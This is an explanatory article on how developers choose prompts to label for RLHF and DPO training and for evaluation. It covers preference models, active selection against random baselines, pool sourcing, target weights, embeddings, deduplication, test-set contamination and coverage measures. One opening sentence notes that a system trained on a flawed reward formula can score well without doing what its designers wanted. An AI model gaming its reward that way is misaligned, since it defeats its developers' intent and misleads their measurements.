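# Choosing which prompts to collect for human feedback and model evaluation

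## Why the choice of prompts matters

A large language model is a program that continues text. The text a user gives it is the prompt, and the text it produces is the response. Developers train the model first on very large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers, but many of its responses are still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind those people prefer. Developers could instead write a formula that rewards good behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this tends to fail because success is hard to define formally, and a system trained on a flawed formula can score well without doing what its designers wanted.

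Human judgements are expensive and, above all, slow to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building one large set of such judgements, puts the cost of each at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced some 2,000 to 3,000 a week over roughly nine months. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small seed set brought almost no gain. That finding concerns curation in general, not prompts alone, but it suggests that what a developer labels matters as well as how much. Tests also take time and money, since someone has to write the questions and mark the answers.

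### Preference pairs and what developers do with them

Human feedback usually comes as preference pairs, in which an annotator marks the better of two responses, usually to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label doesn't record how good either response was, and it is noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that in settings like this one, annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

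To turn such labels into a training signal, developers commonly fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The penalty is about 0.3 when that probability is 73% and about 3 when it is 5%.

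In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt with its response (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B). When this score is put into the preference formula, only the difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) remains. Liu and colleagues point out that estimating w is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. If a feature has the same value in both responses, it drops out, and the pair carries no information about its weight. Features that describe only the prompt therefore always drop out when both responses answer the same prompt. They remain when annotators compare responses to different prompts, a set-up that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tests alongside the usual one.

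With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to earn higher scores, subject to a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the version it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best possible model π under that objective has a known form:

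π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model itself, with *a* as the preferred response:

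loss = −log σ(β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)])

Each training step in direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the steps are larger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO removes a stage of training, but it uses the same pairs, so it depends just as much on which prompts the developer chose to label.

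### How test prompts become a score

An evaluation runs a model on a set of test prompts, scores each response and averages the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, so the average is an estimate with its own error. For a model that answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, therefore comes with a warning that a two-point gap between models on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often noise.

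*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Developers usually want to know generalized accuracy, and only generalized accuracy depends on how the questions relate to that population.

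Some evaluations compare two models on the same prompts and count wins, so the mix of prompts can decide which model wins. For example, a model that wins 55% of coding comparisons and 30% of all others would lose overall with 47.5% of the wins if 70% of the prompts were coding, but would win with 52.5% if 90% were coding.

### The selection loop and its random baseline

Most methods for choosing what to label use the same loop. The developer scores a pool of unlabelled prompts with a selection rule, sends the highest-scoring batch to annotators, retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and repeats. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) apply this loop to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round, they draw a large random set of prompts, have the current model write two responses to each, score the results and keep the top M. GPT-4 labels these in place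 of human annotators, and they retrain the model from its original weights on everything labelled so far. A budget of B labels allows B/M rounds.

The random baseline leaves out the scoring. It draws the same number of prompts uniformly from the same pool and keeps everything else equal, so any difference in the outcome comes from the selection rule. It is a more serious rival than it may sound. A random draw reproduces the pool's proportions on average, cannot inherit a model's blind spots and costs almost nothing to compute. The selection method that Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested took about 20 times as long per round as random choice. The developers of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) began their own search for a prompt mix with a near-uniform random sample of 100,000, which they describe as an empirically strong baseline. (It was only near-uniform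 because they capped one source of chat prompts at 35%.)

### Choosing prompts or choosing responses

Much of the literature on "active" preference learning does not address which prompts to collect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026), for example, generates responses to each prompt with 30 different models and then chooses which two an annotator should compare. Every method it tests uses the same prompts. Its best selection rules match or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data, but they cannot fill gaps in the prompt list, such as a lack of medical questions.

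Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts by how much the predicted preferences between their responses vary. They sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the winner of each pair, and compute the variance of those predictions. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which draws near-identical answers, and high for "How to hack a computer?", which can draw anything from instructions to a refusal. They prove that a prompt with low variance can only produce a small DPO update. In one experiment with human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

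Other methods combine the choice of prompts with the choice of responses. Muldrew and colleagues use a hybrid rule that first keeps the prompts on which the model's possible responses are most spread out, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Oh and colleagues test a similar rule. Melo and colleagues select ready-made bundles of a prompt and two responses. Because these experiments test both choices together, it is hard to tell how much of a gain or failure comes from the choice of prompts.

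### A pool with four groups

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a pool of 100,000 prompts in four groups and has labelled 100 so far, all of them coding or writing prompts.

| Group | Share of pool | Prompts in pool | Labelled so far | Expected in a random draw of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 70,000 | 80 | 140 |
| Writing | 25% | 25,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Medical | 4% | 4,000 | 0 | 8 |
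| Medical, in Swahili | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |

If 1% of the available prompts are in Swahili and 70% are about coding, a random draw of 200 contains two Swahili prompts on average and has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing none. The developer would have to label 1,000 prompts, about 700 of them coding, to get ten Swahili prompts on average. The scoring step in a loop does not necessarily help, because if it scores only a random subset of 200 candidates, that subset has the same 13% chance of containing no Swahili prompts.

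Prompt pools rarely come with these group names attached, so the developer can't simply take some prompts from each group. The groups that matter may also be ones that nobody has thought to name. The developer has to find them from the representations, the labels and the model's behaviour.

### Three meanings of "poorly represented"

The simplest meaning is that few similar prompts have labels. This can be measured by counting similar labelled prompts under some measure of similarity, and the count does not depend on the responses or on what the model has learned. By this standard, both medical groups are missing from the 100 labelled prompts.

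A kind of prompt can also be poorly represented because its features point in a direction that the labelled data don't cover. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that, in the linear reward model, a pair with feature difference d and predicted win probability p adds p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ to the information matrix, which sums what the data reveal about the weights. If no pair differs in a given direction, the matrix contains no information about that direction. Leverage scores measure how far a candidate points into such directions.

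Lastly, the model may be uncertain or wrong on those prompts. This concerns the model's behaviour rather than the data. Uncertainty also differs from error, since a model can be confidently wrong. Influence methods address error by estimating how one training example changes a chosen loss.

These meanings can conflict on the same prompt. Suppose annotators mostly chose the longer response in the 20 writing pairs, and a new prompt is a medical question about sudden chest pain. Its two responses differ mainly in length: one is a long survey of possible causes, and the other is a short instruction to call an ambulance. A count of neighbours flags the prompt because no labelled prompt resembles it. But a check on feature directions finds little wrong, because the writing pairs already provide a good estimate of the effect of length. A check on uncertainty also passes the prompt, because the reward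 model confidently scores the long response higher, even though the short one is better.

A category can have many labels that still don't show what annotators value. If coding has 80 labelled prompts but both responses in every pair included tests, the labels reveal nothing about how much annotators value tests. More coding prompts would help only if one response in a pair included tests and the other didn't. More labels also don't help when annotators are evenly split, for example between two styles of poem. The reward model will predict something near 50% however many labels it gets, and a developer who mistakes this for a lack of data will keep paying for more poem labels. A selection rule should look for epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove.

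Melo and colleagues found that choosing prompts by the preference model's uncertainty alone produced batches of redundant prompts, so they added a term that favours prompts from sparsely covered regions of the representation.

### Improving a model and measuring one

A developer may collect labels to improve a model or to measure it, and a good set of prompts for one purpose can be a bad set for the other. Suppose the model in the example errs on 10% of coding prompts, 20% of writing prompts, 30% of medical prompts and 60% of Swahili prompts. Its error rate over the whole pool is 13.8%. Labelling 50 prompts from each group would be a sensible way to improve the model, but the expected unweighted error rate on those 200 prompts is 30%, more than twice the true rate. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the pool brings the expected estimate back to 13.8%. Active testing applies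 a similar correction when prompts are chosen one at a time with unequal probabilities.

A random draw of 200 prompts has the opposite weakness. It estimates the overall error rate without bias, to within about five points, but about 140 of the labels go to the group that already has the most. With two Swahili prompts in the sample, the measured error rate for Swahili can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

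Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, observed the distortion in experiments where selection rules over-sampled unusual and difficult cases, so the plain average overstated the error. Corrective weights removed the bias, and in linear regression they also produced better models. Training with the same weights gave slightly worse results in neural networks that classified handwritten digits. They suggest that a flexible model's error looks too low on data it has trained on, while a surplus of hard cases makes it look too high, and the two biases partly cancel. Their networks had only about 80,000 parameters, so it is unclear how far the training result carries over to language models. For measurement, they see little downside to using the weights and usually a benefit. However, weighting cannot correct a test that reuses training prompts, because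 the model has already adapted to them. A developer who labels prompts for both training and evaluation therefore needs to keep the two sets separate from the start.

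## Preparing the candidate pool, the target distribution and the representation

Before applying a selection rule, the developer has to decide where the candidate prompts come from, which mix of prompts the model should do well on, and how to represent each prompt as a vector. The example pool of 100,000 prompts includes 1,000 medical questions in Swahili, so a good rule could find them. If the pool had none, no rule could find any, and a coverage measure computed only from the pool would not reveal the gap.

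### Where candidates come from

Product logs contain what people ask of a real system, which depends on what they expect it to do. When OpenAI was building InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, customers seldom sent plain instructions to the existing GPT-3 models. OpenAI therefore had annotators write the first prompts, some based on uses that customers had described in waitlist applications (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Later prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI deleted prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from each user. The dataset was still over 96% English. Among the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something.

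Logs also go out of date. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, so a pool drawn in April would have contained too many of them to represent use in September. Individual users hardly changed their habits, but the people who joined later had different ones.

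Prompts written by annotators are instead limited to what the annotators happen to think of. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 preference data wrote their messages on the spot, so *Decoding Alignment* (2025) infers that there was no pool to select from. A few prolific writers can also dominate the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who completed a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249. But a developer can ask annotators for prompts that are missing, such as medical questions in Swahili.

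*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) compares the variety of crowdworkers' prompts with that of real users' prompts. In embedded samples of 500 from each dataset, the average cosine distance between pairs was 0.751 for Anthropic's crowdworker data and 0.865 for requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. This suggests that real users' prompts are more varied, but an average distance can't show whether a particular group of prompts is present. Two tight clusters that lie far apart would also produce a high average.

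WildChat has documented biases of its own. Its creators offered free access to GPT models on Hugging Face, a site popular with software developers, in exchange for permission to share the chats. *WildChat* (2024) warns that most users probably work in or around IT and that anonymity may attract toxic requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was less common on WildChat, at 0.6% compared with 3.2% on Copilot. WildChat also contains many near-identical requests that appear to be scripted. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that over half of the 15,000 conversations labelled as German began with the same request for ten keywords, so German looks far better covered than it is.

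Such gaps can carry over into preference data, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of over 40,000 preference pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues drew its general and science prompts from WildChat, stratified by topic and complexity, and its coding and multilingual prompts, stratified by language, from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users volunteered. The multilingual part covers 13 languages in proportions that follow ShareGPT's. Chinese makes up 30.2%, and Swahili does not appear. They suspect that the multilingual prompts are fairly easy, because ShareGPT's chats date from before April 2023, when models handled languages other than English badly and users may have asked less of them.

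### Filling gaps with synthetic prompts

When the pool lacks a kind of prompt, a developer can have a language model write some, but simply asking for more prompts soon produces repeats. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a model for five exam questions 200 times, starting afresh each time. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

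Their remedy has three parts. The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce the same idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 10% or more. The program also rejects any idea whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with an earlier one. Each new request lists recent ideas and overcrowded areas to avoid, and some requests name the categories with the fewest ideas. In repeated runs, this cut the share of near-duplicates from 5.6% to zero, at about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates. The share reached zero partly because the filter and the measure use the same threshold, but the improvement held up with a second embedding model.

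A generator that avoids repeats can still miss important cases. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that models seldom generate rare, difficult and safety-relevant conversations unprompted, and that hand-written lists of personas or scenarios cover only what their designer anticipated.

An alternative is to start from existing rare examples. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, did this to build Infinity Instruct Subject, a set of about 1.5 million instructions. They began with roughly 7 million existing instructions and had a language model tag each with the skills and knowledge it required. Merging tags with the same meaning left 21,378. They chose as seeds every instruction with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, a random 30% of those with a tag that occurred 200 to 500 times, and other instructions that were complex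 or hard for a model. A language model then rewrote each seed, for example by adding reasoning steps or making it more concrete. Finally, a strong model compared a trained model's answers with reference answers, identified the trained model's weaknesses and wrote new questions to address them.

Llama-3-8B trained on the resulting data won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, against 22.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The process also made the prompts harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rare seeds. In a more direct test, Du and colleagues trained models on subsets of 20,000 instructions each and found that scores rose with both coverage and difficulty.

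The method can still miss some kinds of prompts. It drops tags with fewer than 100 uses as noise, so a topic that makes up 0.001% of the 7 million instructions (about 70) would be lost before seed selection. The stage that targets weaknesses also tells the model to write its questions in English. Whether a prompt counts as rare depends on its tags. In the example pool, a "medicine" tag would apply to 5,000 prompts, 1,000 of them in Swahili. Because 5,000 is well above the limit of 500, the Swahili prompts would not count as rare unless another tag recorded their language.

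### Writing down the target distribution

A target distribution gives each group *g* a weight t(g), with weights that add up to one. If the model's error rate on a group is e(g), its error rate on the target is the sum of t(g)·e(g) over all groups. If a developer never writes the weights down, the target is whatever mix the data contain. For example, the preference prompts for the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) come from a set that the Olmo developers assembled, and 12.3% of the resulting pairs test precise instruction-following while 11.5% come from WildChat.

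The table applies three sets of weights to the example pool. The first follows usage, assuming the pool mirrors it, and the second weights the four groups equally. The third multiplies usage by the harm an error does, assuming a medical error does ten times as much harm as any other. The error rates come from the earlier example: 10% for coding, 20% for writing, 30% for medical prompts and 60% for Swahili prompts.

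| | By usage | By group | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 25% | 48.3% |
| Writing | 25% | 25% | 17.2% |
| Medical | 4% | 25% | 27.6% |
| Medical, in Swahili | 1% | 25% | 6.9% |
| Swahili share of 200 labels | 2 | 50 | 14 |
| Model's error rate on the target | 13.8% | 30.0% | 20.7% |

The choice of weights can reverse a developer's priorities. Suppose one batch of labels would cut the Swahili error rate from 60% to 30%, and another would cut the coding error rate from 10% to 9%. Under usage weights, the coding batch is better because it lowers the overall error rate by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the Swahili batch. The Swahili batch is better under equal weights (7.5 points compared with 0.25) and under harm weights (2.1 compared with 0.5).

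Usage weights are based on data, but the developer must still choose what to count. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The mean number of conversations per user was 162 and the median was 60, so counting conversations gives heavy users much more influence than counting people does. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user was therefore also a decision about the target distribution. Usage can also understate a need, since people who get poor answers in Swahili may stop asking questions in it.

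Equal weights protect small groups, but the protection depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer splits coding into Python and everything else, the Swahili weight falls from 25% to 20%. If the developer merges the two medical groups and samples the merged group at random, the Swahili weight falls to 6.7%.

Developers have to estimate harm weights because logs don't record how harmful each error would be. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's annotators whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content. A developer who uses harm weights should therefore try several plausible values and see whether the priorities change. Also multiplying by each group's current error rate would show that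 the Swahili group accounts for 20% of the expected harm. That figure is useful for deciding what to label next, but it is a poor target because it changes whenever the model improves.

### What vector stands for a prompt

Most selection rules compare prompts through their representations, so two prompts with nearly the same vector are interchangeable to the rule.

| Representation | Prompts it puts close together | What it can hide | What it needs |
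|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding | Same topic, and sometimes same style | Difficulty | The prompt |
| Language model's hidden state | Similar expected continuations | Which differences annotators care about | The prompt, with or without a response |
| Reward model's last layer | Responses with similar scored qualities | Qualities that past labels never tested | Prompt and response |
| Projected gradient | Examples that would change the model in the same way | Pairs the model already ranks confidently and correctly | Prompt, two responses and a real or guessed label |
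| Topic or skill labels | Same named category | Differences within the category | A list of categories and a classifier |
| Pattern of failing models | Hard for the same models | Topic, and the reason for failure | Marked answers from several models |

Sentence embeddings come from models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have almost the same embedding. This similarity is useful for finding topics, but it can hide differences in difficulty. A request to define a prime number and a request to prove a hard theorem about primes may also lie close together, although a model that handles the first can easily fail on the second.

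A hidden state is a vector that a language model computes while predicting the next word. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, trained small reward models on hidden states of 2,048 numbers each from Gemma 2B, using larger reward models in place of human annotators. The small models matched reward models built from whole language models at judging harmlessness, but did worse than the one built from Gemma 2B at judging helpfulness. A fixed hidden state may therefore omit some of what makes an answer helpful, or make it hard to extract.

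Training on preferences can make those features more prominent. *LRHP* (Wang, Gan et al., 2024) trained a language model to predict which of two responses annotators preferred, and used its final hidden state as a vector for the pair. The researchers then searched existing datasets for pairs similar to a small set about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on what they found before fine-tuning it on data for the specific preference. With Llama 3, the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness was 75.1%, compared with 73.0% when an ordinary hidden state guided the search and 71.2% when they chose the extra pairs at random. This shows that the learned vectors are good at finding more of a known kind of data, but it is weaker evidence that they can find unknown gaps, where a vector shaped by past labels might be a handicap. If no earlier preference depended on whether a Swahili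 answer used the right medical term, training would have done little to make the vector record it.

A projected gradient describes an example by its effect on training. The gradient is the list of changes to the model's weights that would alter the loss fastest. Multiplying it by a random matrix compresses it to a manageable size while roughly preserving similarities between examples. In the linear reward model, a pair with feature difference d and predicted probability p that *a* wins has the gradient −(1 − p)·d if the annotator chooses *a* and p·d if the annotator chooses *b*. These two gradients point in opposite directions, and when p is 95%, the second is 19 times as long as the first. Until someone labels the pair, the developer knows the line the gradient lies along, but not its direction or length.

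Labels such as "health" or "debugging" are easier to read than these vectors, but they capture only the distinctions in the chosen list. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and also clustered each country's conversations separately. The clusters revealed Urdu-English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The 24 topics had absorbed these into broader categories such as "Practical Guidance", which groups questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice.

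The pattern of which models fail a prompt is a direct measure of its difficulty. If five models answer each prompt, a grader can record each failure as 1 and each success as 0, so 0-0-0-1-1 means that only the last two models failed. Five models allow only 32 patterns, so a chess puzzle and a Swahili medical question can easily have the same one. The pattern therefore works better alongside a topic label than alone.

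The choice of representation also affects how many responses a developer must generate first. Embedding 100,000 prompts requires none, whereas using a reward model's last layer to represent a pair of responses for each prompt requires 200,000. Long vectors also cause problems with distances and with "hub" prompts that appear close to many others, which a later section discusses.

### Cleaning the pool

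Near-duplicates waste labels and inflate counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage filter for pretraining datasets, which are much larger. Hashing first finds exact copies. MinHash then turns each document's overlapping word sequences, or n-grams, into a short signature, so a computer can find likely duplicates without comparing every pair of documents. Finally, an edit-distance check on those candidates removes many false matches.

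Deleting repeats would discard information about usage, so a developer who wants usage weights should keep one copy of each prompt with a count. The Apertus team instead kept the repeated prompts and generated new responses for each repetition, which gives those prompts slightly more weight. OpenAI's check for shared openings would catch the German keyword requests, which share a template but may cover different subjects. Capping the number kept would preserve some of that variety.

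Nonsense prompts are a bigger problem for selection than for random sampling, because many selection rules favour prompts that look unusual. Some WildChat users typed only "Hi", which gives an annotator little to judge. Yet a filter can mistake unfamiliar text for nonsense, and automatic language labels are unreliable. For example, some WildChat conversations labelled as Japanese contain Chinese. Filters with other purposes can also remove a larger share of prompts from some groups than from others. For Apertus, a length limit and a check against test questions kept 94.6% of prompts overall, but two sources of precise instruction-following prompts lost 12% to 19%. Counting the prompts left in each group after each filter would show such losses.

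Private details remain a risk even in data that looks anonymous. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some WildChat users revealed sensitive information in the chats themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered out unsafe tasks and tasks that contained personal information. Removing whole prompts probably loses the most in areas like medicine, where people describe their own lives. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead used a script that ran on the participant's own computer and removed names and contact details but kept the rest of the conversation.

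### Keeping feedback prompts and test prompts apart

Setting aside a random test set before selecting prompts for feedback keeps training prompts out of the test and preserves the pool's mix. Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts includes 1,000 in Swahili, and a rule picks 5,000 prompts for feedback, 600 of them in Swahili. Only 400 of the remaining 95,000 prompts are in Swahili, so a random test set drawn from them would be about 0.4% Swahili instead of 1%.

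Splitting by user is also safer than splitting by prompt. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, so no user's prompts appeared in both training and test data. Since Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's habits barely change, a test of the same users' later prompts would probably look easier than a test with new users. Similarly, if a developer generates ten synthetic variants of a seed prompt, all ten belong on the same side of the split as the seed.

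Public test sets need a separate check, because their questions often turn up in training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, appeared in the source of the study's safety training data, 185 of them word for word. For AdvBench, another safety test, 2 of 520 prompts overlapped. The researchers reported results only for the BeaverTails prompts that did not overlap.

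Reworded copies are harder to find. The Beam developers remove a training document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token sequences. That suits long documents, but a 12-token prompt has no such sequence. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a rule designed for prompts, which removes exact matches and any prompt that both overlaps in wording with a test prompt and shares something specific with it, such as a title or a name. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. By design, it kept prompts that shared only a type of task with a test prompt.

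NVIDIA's pipeline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a check on meaning. It uses shared n-grams and embedding similarity to shortlist pairs of training samples and test questions, and a language model then judges whether each pair is a real match or only similar in style. In a trial on altered copies of test questions, including paraphrases and translations, the model caught 87.5% for one benchmark and 79.1% for another, with one false alarm. On the actual training data, the pipeline removed only 0.09% of the samples, but those matched 6% of the benchmark questions it checked. Since the model missed some altered copies in the trial, some reworded test questions probably remained in the training data.

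## Measuring which regions the data leave uncovered

Once every prompt has a vector, a developer can measure which parts of the pool have labelled prompts nearby. Coverage measures compare the labelled prompts with the pool or the target distribution. Diversity measures use only the labelled prompts and show how varied they are. A varied set can still miss most of what users ask for, so it can score high on diversity and low on coverage.

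### Seven measures

In the table, P is a pool of N prompts, L is the set of n labelled prompts, d is a distance between two representations, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The clusters can be known groups or the output of an algorithm such as k-means, which splits vectors into a chosen number of compact groups.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a label | Σ w(c) over clusters c that contain a label, where w(c) is the cluster's weight | How much of the pool shares a cluster with a label | One label counts as much as a thousand |
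| Cluster entropy | −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of labels in cluster c | How evenly the labels spread over clusters | Which clusters are empty |
| k-center radius | max over x in P of [min over s in L of d(x, s)] | How far the worst-covered prompt is from a label | Every prompt except the worst one |
| Facility location | (1/N) Σ over x in P of [max over s in L of sim(x, s)] | How well the nearest label represents an average prompt | Small groups |
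| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the labelled prompts' similarity matrix divided by n | The effective number of distinct prompts | The pool |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | (D/n) Σ over s in L of log ρ(s), plus a constant, where ρ(s) is the distance from s to its m-th nearest labelled neighbour and D is the length of the vectors | How thinly the labels are spread | The pool, and whether isolated prompts make sense |
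| Target classifier | c(x), the estimated probability that x comes from the target and not from L | How easily a model can tell the two sets apart | Small groups, if one looks only at overall accuracy |

In the four-group example, 80 of the 100 labelled prompts are about coding and 20 are about writing, so half of the groups have at least one label. Weighted by size, coverage is 95%, because coding and writing make up 95% of the pool. The weighted figure makes it easy to overlook 5,000 medical prompts that have no labels.

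The cluster entropy of the labels is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to that power gives 1.65, the effective number of groups. The pool has an entropy of 0.77 nats and 2.16 effective groups, so the labels are more concentrated than the pool. But entropy doesn't show which groups lack labels. Replacing 30 coding labels with writing labels would raise the entropy to 0.69 nats and still leave both medical groups empty. Splitting all the labels evenly between the two medical groups would also give 0.69 nats, but would leave 95% of the pool uncovered.

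The Vendi score extends the idea of an effective number to data without clusters. Two unrelated prompts score 2, two identical prompts score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. If prompts within a group were identical and the groups had nothing in common, the labelled set would again score 1.65. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) used *emb-diversity*, a software tool that computes 22 such measures, to check the score on samples of 1,000 lines of text. It rose from 90 for news alone to 138 with paper abstracts added, 179 with text from the code-sharing site GitHub and 203 with YouTube text. Results from the tool also show that the score depends heavily on how the text is represented. With an embedding of meaning, essays by people and by language models on the same topics had similar scores (89.0 and 83.8), but with an embedding of style, the human essays scored 3.3 and the models'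 essays 1.57.

Nearest-neighbour entropy estimates how spread out the distribution behind the labelled prompts is. Melo and colleagues' mathematical term for sparsely covered regions is an estimate of this kind. The formula takes logarithms of distances, so exact duplicates can make the estimate minus infinity.

To use a target classifier, the developer trains it to tell labelled prompts from target prompts, with the two sets weighted equally, and tests it on held-out prompts. The prompts it rates most likely to come from the target are more informative than its overall accuracy. In the example, the best classifier that sees only a prompt's group would guess "labelled" for coding and "target" for everything else. It would give every medical prompt a 100% probability of coming from the target, but its overall accuracy would be 55%, which is close to chance and could make the labelled set look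 adequate. A developer should also read some of the highest-scoring prompts, because a classifier may separate the sets by something trivial such as formatting.

### From a measure to a selection rule

Any measure that compares labels with the pool can become a selection rule: choose the prompts that would improve it most. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for images with the k-center radius. Their greedy version has three steps:

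1. For each unlabelled item, find the distance to its nearest labelled item.
2. Choose the item for which this distance is largest.
3. Count that item as labelled, update the distances and repeat until the batch is full.

Finding the best set is intractable for large pools, but the greedy procedure picks a set whose radius is at most twice the smallest achievable. It can also choose a whole batch without new labels.

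Suppose the example pool lies on a line, with coding prompts at 0, writing prompts at 2, English medical prompts at 6, Swahili medical prompts at 7 and a string of random characters at 20. The coding and writing prompts already have labels. Greedy k-center picks the random string first, because it is 18 away from the nearest labeled prompt. It then picks a Swahili prompt (5 away) and after that an English medical prompt (1 away).

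Facility location gives a different order. It tries to reduce the total distance from all pool prompts to their nearest labeled prompts. A medical prompt reduces the total by about 20,000, a Swahili prompt by about 17,000 and the random string by 18, so the rule picks the medical prompt first. A Swahili prompt would then reduce the total by another 1,000, still far more than the string would.

In a real pool the coding prompts would not all sit on one point. If one more coding label brought the 70,000 coding prompts closer by only 0.02 on average, it would save 1,400 and beat the Swahili prompt. Facility location follows the pool's proportions, so it protects small groups only if the developer replaces those proportions with target weights. With equal weights for the four groups, the Swahili label would be worth 50 times as much as the coding label. (The same rule can also pick small subsets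 of benchmarks, which a later section covers.)

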